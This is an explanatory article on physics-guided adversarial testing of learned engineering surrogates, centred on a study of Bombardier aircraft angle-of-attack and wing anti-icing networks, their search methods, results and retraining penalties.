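# Physics-guided adversarial testing of learned engineering models

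## Learned surrogates, physical laws and operating limits

Physics-guided adversarial testing is a method for finding conditions under which a learned engineering model contradicts physics. The tester specifies the constraints that physics or the system's design places on the model's output, sets the range of conditions the real system could encounter, and runs an optimisation to find the worst violation within that range. *Physics-Guided Adversarial Machine Learning for Aircraft Systems Simulation* (Ben Braiek, Reid and Khomh, 2022) gave the method its name. Researchers who work on power grids, rivers, molecules and fluid flow run similar searches, mostly under other names.

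The models under test are surrogates, which are models learned from data that stand in for slower simulations or for measurements. To find the flow around a wing, an engineer can solve the equations of fluid motion numerically on a fine grid, or put instruments on an aircraft and fly it. Both take time, and flight tests are also expensive. A neural network trained on enough past runs can predict results for new conditions almost at once. This speed matters most when someone needs thousands of answers, as in parameter studies, engineering design and control, all of which *Learnable composition for neural operators* (2026) mentions. Some surrogates return a single number, such as the temperature at one sensor, and others return a whole field of pressures or velocities. *PhysicsBench* (2026), a benchmark for engineering models, describes both.

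Many surrogates that predict fields are neural operators. A neural operator is a neural network that maps a whole input function, such as an initial flow field, to a whole solution field, whereas an ordinary network maps one fixed-length list of numbers to another. Developers can therefore often train a neural operator on one grid and run it on another. The Fourier neural operator (FNO) splits the field into waves of different lengths, reweights the long ones and discards the shortest. *PhysGuard* (2026) notes in a comparison of designs that this biases the FNO towards smooth fields. DeepONet combines two networks, one for the input function and one for the location where the user wants the solution. The convolutional neural operator (CNO) filters the field at several scales, and Transolver groups points of the domain into learned slices and relates the slices to one another.

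### What an average error leaves out

Developers usually judge a surrogate by its average error on held-out data, which are examples kept out of training. An average over thousands of cases can be low even when the surrogate is badly wrong on a few of them. The held-out cases also tend to come from the same test campaign as the training cases, so both sets have the same gaps. Ben Braiek and colleagues argue that this is a problem with experimental data in general, because without evidence that the data match the operating conditions, a good fit gives little information about how a model behaves in conditions that nobody recorded.

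A less obvious problem is that the error measure may not reflect the physics an engineer cares about. A common measure for fields is the relative L2 error, which is the root-sum-square of the error over the field divided by the root-sum-square of the reference field. Chakraborty and Chen (2026), in *Do Better Scores Mean Better Physics?*, compared neural operators that forecast the air velocity around an airfoil from the preceding 20 frames of measurement. A CNO had a relative L2 error in velocity of about 0.102, against 0.121 for the hybrid baseline. But its error in fluctuation energy, the energy in the velocity's departures from its time average, was 0.653 against 0.533. Choosing between the two models on velocity error would therefore favor the one that predicts the flow's unsteadiness less accurately.

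They also did something cruder, and I think more telling, to the baseline's forecasts.

Chakraborty and Chen left the time-averaged velocity unchanged and shrank the predicted fluctuations by 2.5% in one direction and 6.5% in the other. Both benchmark errors fell slightly, but the predictions, which had captured only about 81.5% of the measured fluctuation energy, now captured 75.6%. This shows that benchmark scores can improve while physical accuracy worsens, but not how often that happens. The evidence covers one airfoil and 23 experimental runs, and the shrink factors were tuned on the same data.

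Pressure, velocity and temperature depend on one another through the governing equations, so a network that fits each of them closely on average can still produce a combination that no real fluid could have. *Neural Operator based Multi-Field Reconstruction of Inner Solar Boundary State* (2026) describes this risk for black-box regression. *Learnable composition for neural operators* likewise warns that a low field error does not guarantee conservation or accurate total loads on a structure.

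### From adversarial examples to physical quantities

The idea of searching for failures comes from image recognition, where changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify it. An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a model get it wrong. The usual test requires that the output stay the same when any change δ, up to some small size, is added to an input x. For a model f that returns a number, the requirement becomes |f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ ε for some small ε.

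Testing whether a model's output stays the same after a small input change works for labels, because a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a few pixels change. But physical quantities change when their causes do. A useless pipe model that returns the same pressure drop whatever the flow would pass this test at every input.

Sun (2026) develops this objection for neural operators in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*. A search for the largest change in the model's output will drift towards inputs where the true solution is itself sensitive, and the model may be exactly right there. Comparing the new output with the old correct answer has the same flaw, since that answer belongs to a different input. Sun instead reruns the solver at the altered input and measures the gap between the model's output and the solver's. That gap should stay small even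 when the output changes. Where rerunning the solver takes too much computation, a physical rule can replace it, because the rule constrains how the output should respond.

### The search problem

Nearly all the tests in this field fit one template. Given a model f, an operating envelope E, a violation measure v and a tolerance t:

maximise v(x) over all x in E, and report x as a counterexample if v(x) > t.

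The model f is the surrogate. The operating envelope E is the set of inputs that the real system could foreseeably encounter, subject to any limits that tie several inputs together. A physical rule is a requirement from physics or design knowledge that the outputs must meet. The function v measures how badly the outputs break that rule, with larger values for worse breaches. To compute v, the tester runs f, sometimes more than once, so x may stand for a pair of related inputs.

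The tolerance t is how far an output may depart from the rule before it counts as a violation. Sensors are noisy, and a surrogate trained on noisy data will not obey any rule exactly. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) add in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* that t must exceed the numerical floor, which is the error the measuring procedure makes even on a correct solution. A counterexample is an input in E whose violation v is larger than t, and the worst-case violation is the largest value of v in E.

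Adversarial search carries out the optimisation by using the results so far to choose the next input, whereas random sampling ignores them. How well it can choose depends on the tester's access to the model. With white-box access, the tester can see the model's internals and compute a gradient, the direction in which a small change of input raises v fastest. With black-box access, the tester can only submit inputs and read outputs. Ben Braiek and colleagues use black-box algorithms that keep a population of candidate inputs and move or recombine the most promising ones. If v compares the model with a solver, its gradient depends on the solver's gradient as well as the model's. Sun uses both, but many engineering codes do not provide a gradient.

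### Kinds of physical rule

| Kind of rule | Example | What v measures |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | Pushing more water through the same pipe takes a larger pressure drop | Predicted drop at the lower flow minus predicted drop at the higher flow |
| Invariance or symmetry | Mirroring a channel and its inflow mirrors the flow | Difference between the mirrored prediction and the prediction for the mirrored input |
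| Conservation | At a steady pipe junction, inflow equals outflow | Size of the imbalance |
| Bound | The concentration of a chemical cannot fall below zero | Distance of the prediction below zero |
| Agreement with a reference solver | The predicted flow field matches the solver's field for the same input | Relative L2 error between the two fields |

A reference solver is the trusted numerical simulation that the surrogate imitates. Li and colleagues sort rules slightly differently and add scaling. Under scaling, two flows in the same regime that differ in size and speed but have the same ratio of inertia to friction should look alike once the tester rescales them.

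Some of these rules are more certain than others. Conservation of mass is a law of nature, and a surrogate that breaks it by more than the tolerance is wrong. Other rules come from knowledge of the design. For example, a heater delivers more power as a room cools because it is wired to a thermostat. If a surrogate of the heater behaves otherwise, the engineer should check the wiring diagram as well as the surrogate. Ben Braiek and colleagues accept rules based on either first principles or prior knowledge of the system, and leave domain experts to write them.

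Engineering limits, unlike physical laws, can be broken. A power line, for example, can carry more than its rated current. If a search finds an input at which a learned controller would overload the line, the prediction may be physically correct even though the recommended action is dangerous. That result shows a safety problem, but it isn't evidence that the model has the physics wrong. Agreement with a solver is also an imperfect test of the physics, because the solver only approximates nature and a surrogate that disagrees with it could in principle be closer to the truth.

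### Testing without the right answer

Engineers usually test a program by running it and comparing its output with the correct output. For a surrogate, the correct output is often unavailable because getting it would take a long simulation or another test flight, which the surrogate was built to avoid. Software engineers call this the test oracle problem, where an oracle is anything that can supply the correct answer.

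A metamorphic relation is an expected relation between a model's outputs on two or more related inputs. A tester can check it without knowing the correct output for any of them. Hiremath, Claus and colleagues (2020), in *Automated identification of metamorphic test scenarios for an ocean-modeling application*, write it as f(g(X)) = h(f(X)), where f is the model, g changes the input X in a known way, and h is the change that should follow in the output. Trend rules have the same structure, with an inequality in place of the equals sign.

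Hiremath and colleagues give the example of a program that computes the average kinetic energy of the ocean surface from a map of sea level. Slopes in sea level determine the currents, and the energy depends on the squares of the current speeds. If every hill in the map becomes a hollow of the same size, each current reverses but the energy stays the same. In this case g flips the sign of sea level and h does nothing. The check can be run without knowing the true energy. The map also wraps around at its edges, so shifting it sideways should not change the energy either. Hiremath and colleagues supply two versions of the program, one of which ignores the wrap-around, and a sideways shift can expose it.

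A model can satisfy a metamorphic relation and still be wrong. For example, a program that returned zero energy for every map would pass both ocean checks. Each relation also holds only under certain conditions. Mirror symmetry for flow past an obstacle requires symmetric geometry and boundary conditions. If either is asymmetric, a failed check may be due to a fault in the test rather than in the model. Li and colleagues therefore screen each candidate relation before they use it.

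### Limiting the inputs

Without an operating envelope, the search for failures is too easy. The optimiser will soon produce test cases such as an aircraft at a temperature found nowhere in the atmosphere, where the surrogate's predictions don't matter to engineers.

The simplest envelope gives each input its own range. Together the ranges form a box, whose corners may include combinations that cannot occur. An aircraft may reach a certain airspeed and a certain altitude separately, but perhaps never both at once. Coupled limits exclude such combinations. Ben Braiek and colleagues tie both airspeed and outside temperature to altitude, and lower the permitted airspeed further when the slats and flaps are out. Aviation rules contain many such limits. Where the speed limit varies with altitude, the eCFR's *Part 25—Airworthiness Standards* (2026), the online text of the US regulations, requires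 a cockpit indicator that shows the variation. In Europe, CS 25.333, which is close to EASA's *CS 25.331 Symmetric manoeuvring conditions*, requires a structure to be strong enough at every combination of airspeed and load factor on or within the edge of a manoeuvring envelope.

Another approach starts from a real data point and permits only inputs within a set distance of it. Sun does this with a ball of radius ε around an input function. The ball is easy to define and keeps the search near real data, but inputs inside it may still be physically impossible, and a small ball leaves most of the operating range untested. A tester can also admit only inputs whose likelihood under a statistical model of the system is above a threshold. This suits systems with too many coupled variables to set limits by hand, such as the positions of atoms in a molecule. However, it excludes rare conditions, which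 may include the ones that matter for safety.

### "All foreseeable operating conditions"

Ben Braiek and colleagues justify their envelope by a requirement in part 25 of the US federal aviation regulations, which covers large passenger aircraft. In their quotation, equipment must perform its intended functions "under all foreseeable operating conditions". This slightly alters § 25.1309(a), which until 2024 read "under any foreseeable operating condition". That earlier wording appears in LegalFix's *§ 25.1309* and in an outdated version on the Federal Aviation Administration's website, *Sec. 25.1309 Equipment systems and installations* (2022).

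That section no longer contains the phrase, because the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule in force since 26 September 2024, rewrote the section. Equipment that the regulations require, or whose malfunction would reduce safety, must now "perform as intended under the airplane operating and environmental conditions", while other equipment only has to cause no harm. The wording "all foreseeable operating conditions" still appears in § 25.1322 of the eCFR, where it concerns whether pilots can detect and understand alerts.

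Neither section mentions learned models. The requirements apply to equipment, and they bear on a surrogate only through an engineering argument. Anyone who relies on a surrogate to show that a system works in every approved condition needs the surrogate to be right in all of them. The accompanying guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), applies § 25.1309 to the aircraft's approved operating conditions, on the ground and in flight, so those conditions are a natural starting point for E.

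### Finding failures and proving their absence

Anyone with the model can confirm a counterexample by running the model at the reported input. A search that finds no violation is much less conclusive, because the optimiser may have stopped at a local maximum of v when a higher one exists elsewhere in the envelope. Each input tried gives a lower bound on the worst-case violation. If v reaches 3 somewhere in E, the maximum is at least 3, but it could be 30.

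Establishing an upper bound on violations requires a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no violation larger than a stated size exists in a stated set of inputs. Certification usually requires white-box access, and the computation grows quickly with the size of the network, so most studies in this field search for violations instead of proving bounds. Inputs that vary continuously cannot all be checked one by one. Aviation regulators faced a similar difficulty with conventional systems. Because exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible or impractical, FAA guidance lets manufacturers rely on disciplined development procedures to prevent errors.

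## Aircraft performance and wing anti-icing: searching for broken physical rules

Ben Braiek and colleagues worked with Bombardier, a Canadian aircraft maker, on two surrogates trained on flight-test data. One predicts the aircraft's angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The other predicts how warm the front edge of the wing gets when the anti-icing system blows hot air through it. Each data point represents a stretch of steady flight, when conditions stay constant long enough for equilibrium physics to apply.

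The angle-of-attack model has four inputs: airspeed, aircraft weight, slat position and flap angle. Slats, at the front of the wing, and flaps, at the back, are movable surfaces that pilots extend to fly slowly. Speed and weight are often stable during a flight, so the engineers could extract 1,338 steady points from their test campaigns.

Data for the anti-icing model are much harder to get. One usable point can take tens of minutes of flight with the system in a precise configuration, and the engineers had only 90 points. The network must learn from these how eight inputs affect the readings of two temperature sensors. The inputs are airspeed, altitude, angle of attack, slat position, flap angle, the pressure and temperature of the hot air where it enters the wing, and the total air temperature. Total air temperature is what a thermometer reads when the aircraft brings the outside air to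 a stop against it, so it is higher than the temperature of the undisturbed air.

Both surrogates are ordinary feedforward networks with three hidden layers. The layers have 128, 64 and 32 units in the angle-of-attack network and 256, 128 and 64 in the anti-icing network. On held-out flights, the angle-of-attack network had a root-mean-square error of about 0.5°. The anti-icing network was off by about 4.1°C at one sensor and 7.5°C at the other.

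### Rules from lift

In steady, nearly level flight, lift equals weight. The lift equation then gives

W = ½ ρ₀ V² S C,

where W is the weight, ρ₀ the density of air at sea level, V the calibrated airspeed, S the wing area and C the lift coefficient, a number for how much lift the wing makes at a given speed. Calibrated airspeed comes from the pressure of the oncoming air, so it already allows for thinner air at altitude, and the model can do without altitude as an input. (At high speed the air compresses and the equation needs a correction.) Well below the stall, C grows roughly in a straight line with the angle of attack.

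The trends follow from solving for C = 2W / (ρ₀ V² S). A faster aircraft needs a smaller lift coefficient and so a smaller angle of attack, while a heavier one needs a larger angle. Extended flaps give more lift at the same angle, so the aircraft can fly at a smaller angle. Ben Braiek and colleagues combine these trends into two opposite rules. The predicted angle should rise when speed falls, weight rises, and the flaps and slats retract, and it should fall when all of these change in the opposite direction.

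The part about slats has weaker support than the rest. Slats mainly let the wing reach a higher angle of attack before it stalls, and they may add little lift at a given angle. The paper derives the trends for speed and weight from Newton's laws, but it presents the trend for slats and flaps as something engineers expect to observe in normal operations.

### Rules from heat transfer

For the wing skin, the paper argues in words from convection and conservation of energy. A simple balance reproduces most of the argument. In steady flight the skin gains as much heat from the hot air inside as it loses to the air outside. If heat flows along the wing are small, then

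T_skin = (a T_hot + b T_air) / (a + b),

where T_hot is the temperature of the hot air at the wing root, T_air is the total air temperature, and a and b measure how easily heat passes from the hot air to the skin and from the skin to the outside. The skin temperature is thus a weighted average of the two air temperatures. Higher pressure at the wing root pushes more hot air through the wing, which raises a and warms the skin. Faster flight raises b and cools it. Higher altitude means thinner air, which lowers b and warms it. A larger angle of attack speeds up the flow over the top of the wing, and the rules count this as cooling.

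| Input that increases | Expected skin temperature, system on | Expected skin temperature, system off |
|---|---|---|
| Hot-air temperature at the wing root | Rises | No rule |
| Hot-air pressure at the wing root | Rises | Rises |
| Total air temperature | Rises | Rises |
| Altitude | Rises | No rule |
| Airspeed | Falls | No rule |
| Angle of attack | Falls | Falls |

As with lift, each set of trends becomes one rule for a warmer skin and a mirror-image rule for a colder one. Slats and flaps don't appear in these rules because they change the flow locally, and their effect on a sensor depends on its exact position. Predicting this effect would take a detailed flow simulation.

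When the anti-icing system is off, no hot air flows and, according to the paper, the skin settles at the total air temperature. Pressure at the wing root and angle of attack should then have no effect of their own, yet the rules for this case still include both. Including them does no harm, since a correct model would still pass. But the engineers could have run a much stricter test by requiring the predicted skin temperature to equal the total air temperature within a tolerance.

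The engineering team did use exact relations of this kind in training. To get more data from the 90 flights, they wrote formulas for artificial data points, all consistent with the balance above. Setting the pressure to zero makes the skin as cold as the outside air, and setting the airspeed to zero makes it as hot as the air inside. Raising both air temperatures by the same amount, up to 10 degrees, raises the skin temperature by that amount too. The training program applied one of these formulas at random about half the time, so the anti-icing network had been trained on some physical rules before anyone tested it. The equal temperature shift would also have made a good test, because it determines how much the skin temperature should change as well as in which direction.

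### Directional and invariance tests

A directional test compares the network's prediction at a real flight x with its prediction at an altered flight x̂, and checks that the output moved the right way. An invariance test checks that the output stayed about the same. Neither needs a measurement at x̂. Ben Braiek and colleagues define a deviation that is large when the prediction goes wrong:

- f(x) − f(x̂), if the output should rise;
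- f(x̂) − f(x), if it should fall;
- |f(x) − f(x̂)|, if it should stay the same.

The altered flight is a counterexample if the deviation exceeds the tolerance the domain experts set for that output. An earlier version without a tolerance reported many failures in which the prediction had moved only slightly in the wrong direction.

An example with invented numbers shows how the test works and how much error it allows. Suppose an aircraft flies at an angle of attack of 4.0° and its wing produces no lift at −2.0°, so the lift coefficient is proportional to the angle plus 2°. The tester raises the speed by 5% and keeps the weight the same. The required lift coefficient falls to 1/1.05² = 0.907 of its old value, so the angle plus 2° falls from 6.0° to 5.44°, and the correct new angle is 3.44°. Suppose also that the tolerance is 0.2° and the network is exactly right at the original speed.

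| Predicted angle at the higher speed | Deviation | Result of the test | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.50° | 0.50° | Counterexample | 1.06° |
| 4.15° | 0.15° | Pass, within tolerance | 0.71° |
| 4.00° | 0° | Pass | 0.56° |
| 1.00° | −3.00° | Pass | 2.44° |

The unchanged prediction of 4.00° passes, although the aircraft's true angle has dropped by more than half a degree. The prediction of 1.00° has the largest error in the table, but it passes too, because it moved in the right direction. A network that returned 4° for every flight would pass every test of both kinds, like the ocean program that always returns zero. Only a comparison with measured data would reveal the error.

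The invariance rules have a different weakness, which is that they can fail a correct model. Ben Braiek and colleagues acknowledge that neither system has a physical invariance to test. They added a rule that small changes to the inputs should leave the output nearly constant, because the real systems respond smoothly and a usable simulator should too. This is reasonable, but the real output does change. In the invented example, a 1% increase in speed lowers the correct angle by about 0.12°. If the tester allowed speed changes of 1% and output changes of only 0.1°, a perfect model would fail. The two tolerances have to fit the system's true sensitivity. For the skin temperature, the equal-shift formula sets a minimum. If both air temperatures may rise by one degree, the permitted change in output must be at least one degree.

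The experts set the tolerances using their own judgment and the aircraft's operating specifications. The paper doesn't report the values, so readers can't check whether they are appropriate.

### Keeping the altered flights realistic

The search builds a box of permitted inputs around each real flight. If a rule says that speed goes up, the altered speed may lie anywhere between its value in the real flight and the top of its range. Inputs that the rule leaves out are supposed to stay constant, apart from a narrow band for measurement noise. (The printed formula for this band has the minimum and maximum swapped. Taken literally it would let the "constant" inputs roam over their whole range, which is surely not what the authors meant.)

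Inside the box, an altered flight must also stay within the coupled limits on altitude and airspeed, on altitude and outside temperature, and on airspeed with slats or flaps out. These limits come from Bombardier's internal specifications. The angle-of-attack model has no altitude input, so only the last limit can apply to it directly. It may explain why most randomly altered flights for this model were invalid, since a random draw can easily pair a high speed with extended flaps.

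The limits for the anti-icing model look too loose when checked against the lift equation. The rule for a warmer skin raises the aircraft's altitude and lowers its speed and angle of attack, and all three changes reduce lift. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the altered flight is 10% slower in air that is 10% thinner. Lift at a given angle falls to 0.9² × 0.9, or about 73% of what it was, and the smaller angle cuts it further. To stay level, the aircraft would have to weigh at least 27% less. Burning fuel makes an aircraft lighter, so a small change of this kind describes a possible flight, but a large one may not. Weight isn't among the model's inputs, and none of the limits named in the paper would catch the problem. The rules for the first surrogate include the lift relation, which could have been used to screen the second surrogate's inputs.

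### How the search runs

For every pair of a real flight and a rule, the program does the following:

1. It builds the box and fills it with a random population of altered flights.
2. It runs the network on each of them and computes the deviation from the rule.
3. It saves every altered flight that meets the limits and has a deviation above the tolerance.
4. It uses the deviations to produce a new population, and returns to step 2 until it reaches a set number of rounds.

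Ben Braiek and colleagues changed their optimiser to collect every counterexample it found during the search, where an ordinary optimiser would keep only the best solution, because they wanted many failures from different regions. They later used these counterexamples to retrain the networks.

They compared two ways of carrying out step 4. Particle swarm optimisation treats each altered flight as a particle that moves through the box. In its standard form, with the settings the authors chose, the rule for a particle at position x with velocity v is

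v ← 0.8 v + 0.65 r₁ (p − x) + 0.75 r₂ (g − x), then x ← x + v.

Here p is the worst failure this particle has found, g is the worst any particle has found, and r₁ and r₂ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1. The first term keeps the particle moving in the same direction. The other two pull it towards places where the network did badly.

A genetic algorithm instead creates new flights from old ones. It picks 30% of the population as parents through small tournaments that favor flights with high deviations. Each child takes its first few inputs from one parent and the rest from the other. The algorithm then randomly alters the child with a probability of 0.25, to keep the population varied.

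The baseline, random sampling, drew the same number of flights from the same boxes and checked them against the same limits. The comparison slightly favors the other two methods, because the authors tuned those methods' settings to find as many unique valid inputs as possible, and random sampling has no settings to tune.

The flights were split into ten parts, with nine used for training at a time. Separate searches started from the training flights and from the held-out flights, and the results were averaged over the ten splits and at least five runs.

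### Counts and budgets

All three methods found counterexamples in both networks. The table gives the average number of unique ones, starting from the training flights.

| Model | Inputs generated | Random sampling | Particle swarm | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | 361,000 | 1,302 | 9,340 | 920 |
| Angle of attack | 903,000 | 3,186 | 25,134 | 2,161 |
| Anti-icing | 361,000 | 30 | 1,100 | 17 |
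| Anti-icing | 903,000 | 67 | 3,885 | 56 |

With the larger budget, the swarm found about 8 times as many counterexamples as random sampling for angle of attack and about 58 times as many for anti-icing. The genetic algorithm unexpectedly did worse than random sampling in seven of the eight comparisons, including those that start from held-out flights.

Violations were about as common around flights the network had trained on as around flights it hadn't. For angle of attack, 2.8% of the swarm's inputs were unique counterexamples in both cases. Fitting a flight closely evidently does little to correct the network's trend for similar inputs.

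The numbers of counterexamples mean little without the budgets. Random sampling's count for angle of attack grew by a factor of 2.4 when the budget grew by a factor of 2.5, so a tester with ten times the computing time would report about ten times as many. The paper also does not report how large the violations are. The 25,134 altered flights could all be slightly over the tolerance, or some could be wrong by several degrees. An engineer deciding whether to use the model would want to know the largest violation found, and the search computes it at every step.

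Random sampling, unlike the swarm, can estimate how common the failures are. About 31% of its altered flights for angle of attack were valid, and about 1.1% of the valid ones broke a rule. For anti-icing, the share was roughly 1 in 12,000. This lower rate doesn't show that the anti-icing network, with its 90 flights and larger errors, has learned the physics better. The tolerances are in different units, and the directional rules are easier to satisfy when many inputs change at once. A random draw from the box pushes up to six inputs in the warming direction, often by a lot, and even a poor model will then usually predict a warmer skin.

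### Valid inputs and duplicates

The next table shows the share of generated inputs that met the limits and the share of counterexamples that the program discarded as duplicates.

| Search | Valid, angle of attack | Duplicates, angle of attack | Valid, anti-icing | Duplicates, anti-icing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 31.4% | 0% | 90.2% | 0% |
| Particle swarm | 44.4% | 31.6% | 99.1% | 81.6% |
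| Genetic algorithm | 27.6% | 10.5% | 82.5% | 34.8% |

Ben Braiek and colleagues note that the methods that produce more valid inputs also find more counterexamples, and suggest that a search which stays in valid regions longer will find more failures. That can explain only a small part of the swarm's lead, most of which must come from steering towards failures. For angle of attack, the swarm produced 1.4 times as many valid inputs as random sampling but 8 times as many counterexamples. For anti-icing, it produced 1.1 times as many valid inputs but 58 times as many counterexamples.

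The genetic algorithm's low share of valid inputs may be due to how it combines parent inputs. A child that takes a high speed from one parent and extended flaps from the other breaks a limit that both parents obeyed.

More than four fifths of the swarm's anti-icing counterexamples were exact copies of earlier ones. The authors take this as a sign that the swarm relied too heavily on its best previous finds and kept searching near them. The search budgets probably made this worse. The two models received the same totals, but anti-icing had a fifteenth as many starting flights, so each flight got about fifteen times as many tries, and extra rounds add little once a swarm has converged.

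The program counts two inputs as duplicates only if the distance between them is zero, so removing duplicates doesn't solve the problem. Two flights that differ by a hundredth of a knot count as two failures, though an engineer would call them one. The 25,134 failures could come from thousands of separate weak spots or from a few dozen.

*Debugging and Testing Deep Learning Software Systems*, the doctoral thesis that contains the aircraft study (Ben Braiek, 2022), offers some indirect evidence on this. Another chapter applies similar searches to networks that classify images, sound and text, and reports how many of the original inputs led to at least one failure. One image classifier got 2.5% of randomly altered pictures wrong and 9.9% of those selected by a particle swarm, but the share of original pictures with any failure rose only from 20.5% to 23.0%. For one of the audio classifiers,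 the swarm more than doubled the failure rate, while the share of recordings with any failure fell from 88% to 84%. In both cases, the swarm mostly found more failures around inputs for which random sampling could already find them. The aircraft study doesn't report the corresponding share of flights, which would have been easy to compute and more informative than the total number of failures. Measuring how much of the operating envelope fails, as other researchers did for aircraft braking distance, avoids this double counting.

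### Which rules failed

The angle-of-attack network almost always passed the invariance tests. Its failures were directional, split about evenly between the rule for a larger angle and the rule for a smaller one. The even split is unsurprising because the two rules mirror each other. A prediction that moves the wrong way from flight A to flight B also moves the wrong way from B to A.

The anti-icing network failed a large proportion of its invariance tests, meaning that small changes in the inputs made its predicted temperatures jump. Ben Braiek and colleagues attribute this to the small number of flights and the complexity of the system. With 448 hidden units and only 90 data points, a network's predictions can still vary sharply between those points, even with a training penalty that discourages large weights.

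Among the directional rules, those for a colder skin produced more counterexamples than those for a warmer one. The authors attribute this to a shortage of cold readings in the flight tests, since the anti-icing system exists to keep the skin warm. The rules for a colder skin therefore push the altered flights into conditions with little data. Ice forms when the skin gets too cold, so an engineer would rely on the model most in the conditions where it is least reliable. An average error over the 90 flights would not reveal this weakness, because most of those flights had warm wings.

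### How far the trends hold

Two senior Bombardier engineers, one specializing in aircraft performance and the other in thermodynamics, gave their opinions of the search in separate interviews. They already validate simulators by asking how an output would change if one input rose by 1%, and they saw the search as a way to ask such questions on a large scale. They warned that in more complicated systems, large changes or changes to several inputs together can have effects that the simple trends leave out, so the tester would need to restrict the search further.

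The method is somewhat inconsistent about where the rules apply. The paper describes them as local, to be applied near real flights, but the box runs from the real flight to the end of each input's range, and the search looks for the largest deviation anywhere inside it. If a trend reverses somewhere in the box, the search will tend to go there and report an error in the rule as a fault in the network.

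The rule can fail only where one of the separate trends reverses. If the skin gets warmer with every increase in pressure and every decrease in airspeed, whatever the other inputs are, then doing both must warm it too. The heat balance has one such reversal. More pressure at the wing root warms the skin as long as the air arriving there is hotter than the total air temperature, but cools it if the air is colder. An anti-icing system in normal use keeps the air well above that temperature, but a search over the full range of every input needs a limit to keep it there.

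Li and colleagues handle such cases by judging separately whether a rule applies to an input and whether the model obeys it, so a failed test outside the rule's scope doesn't count against the model. Ben Braiek and colleagues don't make this separate judgment. They limit the altered conditions to ones in which the aircraft could fly, but the trend may not hold in all of them.

### Proving a trend or building it in

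Later researchers have kept the directional rule but looked for a stronger check than a search. A function is monotone in an input if its output never reverses direction as that input increases. *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) expresses a physical property of heat flow in a rod as a monotonicity rule and aims to certify that a trained network obeys it. Such a certificate would also cover the parts of the box that no particle visited.

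Exact checking takes more computation. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that checking whether an arbitrary trained network is monotone is exactly as hard as certifying its robustness to small input changes. No known algorithm solves either problem quickly in every case. Networks with smooth, S-shaped activation functions are even harder to check, which explains why existing checkers handle only piecewise-linear networks. The Bombardier networks are piecewise-linear. The one for angle of attack has only four inputs and 224 hidden units, so an exact check of its trends might well be practical, and it would be a better use of computing time than another million random flights.

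The other option is to design the network so that it can't break the trend. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) compared three kinds of model that combine a series of values over time: monotone by design, trained with a penalty for violations, and unconstrained. Models that were monotone by design had no violations on any of 128,724 ordered pairs of test inputs, while unconstrained models failed between a third and nearly two thirds of the tests that used deliberately chosen pairs. Models trained with a penalty fell in between. With the full training data, the paper reports parity in accuracy on mechanisms in or near the family that the proposed monotone model can learn.

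The lift rules would suit such a design, since the trends for speed and weight hold throughout normal flight. Most of the anti-icing rules would suit it too, because a monotone function can be flat, as the response to airspeed should be when the system is off. The designer would still have to check the size of each response against flight data, because the constraint would also allow a flat response to airspeed when the system is on, which would be wrong.

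## Retraining the aircraft models on the failures found

After the search, Ben Braiek and colleagues used the counterexamples to retrain both networks. In ordinary adversarial training, developers add the failures to the training data with their correct labels and train again. An altered flight has no such label, and only another flight test could supply one. Surrogates of simulations have the same problem. *Staying on the Attractor* (2026), a paper on turbulence models, points out that a valid label for an altered input requires a new simulation.

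The engineers know which way the output should move, so the program stores each altered flight x̂ with the real flight x it came from, the expected direction of change and the tolerance t.

### A penalty for moving the wrong way

During retraining, each stored counterexample adds a penalty to the quantity that the training program minimises. The penalty is

- (max(t, f(x) − f(x̂)) − t)², if the output should rise;
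- (max(t, f(x̂) − f(x)) − t)², if it should fall;
- max(t², (f(x) − f(x̂))²) − t², if it should stay the same.

All three are zero when the deviation is within the tolerance. Beyond it, the penalty for a wrong direction is the square of the excess.

In the invented example from the previous section, the network wrongly raised its prediction from 4.00° to 4.50° at the higher speed, and the tolerance was 0.2°. The excess is 0.30° and the penalty is 0.09. Retraining can reduce the penalty by lowering the second prediction or raising the first, though the measured angle for the real flight discourages the latter. Like the tests, the penalty discourages wrong slopes but doesn't push the network toward the right one. It falls to zero once the second prediction reaches 4.20°, but the correct angle is 3.44°, so an error of 0.76° can remain.

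Ben Braiek and colleagues adapted the aircraft penalty from the hinge loss, which developers use to train classifiers. The hinge loss requires each example to lie on the correct side of a boundary by some margin. The aircraft penalty instead allows a small movement in the wrong direction. An earlier version without this tolerance pushed the network to follow the theoretical rules too strictly for real sensor data.

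The penalty is harsher for outputs that should stay the same, and the paper doesn't explain why. A deviation of 0.50° gives a penalty of 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21 under this invariance rule, compared with 0.09 under a directional rule. The relative difference is much larger just above the tolerance, where a deviation of 0.21° gives a penalty of 0.0041 under the invariance rule and 0.0001 under a directional one.

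A similar penalty can work without counterexamples. *Physics-Informed Condition Monitoring of SiC Power Modules* (2026), which estimates wear in semiconductor switches, penalises the square of any negative slope at the training points, since wear can only accumulate. This avoids searching for counterexamples, but it enforces the trend only where there are data.

### Weighing the penalty against the data

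The training program processes the flights in small batches and adjusts the network after each one. For every batch it tries to reduce

data error + λ × penalty,

where both terms are averages over the batch and λ is a weight. (The printed pseudocode adds the data error a second time where the penalty belongs. A program that followed it would never train on the violations, so the formula in the text is surely the intended one.)

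A fixed λ caused two difficulties. The network had already learned the flight data, so retraining began with a low data error and a high penalty, and it would reduce the penalty while letting the data error grow. Some batches also came with many counterexamples and others with none. The program therefore resets the weight for each batch that has a penalty:

λ = 10^⌊log₁₀(B/R)⌋.

B is the average data error before retraining, R is the batch's penalty, and the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. If the network starts with an error of 0.5°, B is 0.25. A penalty of 0.09 then gets a weight of 1, a penalty of 9 gets 0.01, and a penalty of 0.0009 gets 100, so the weighted penalty is 0.09 in all three cases. The rule always keeps the weighted penalty between a tenth of B and B.

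This makes training push hardest on batches whose violations have almost gone, which may worsen the fit to the flight data. The paper doesn't discuss this side effect. If the excess shrinks to a tenth, the penalty shrinks to a hundredth and λ grows a hundredfold. The push on the prediction is proportional to λ times the excess, so it becomes ten times stronger.

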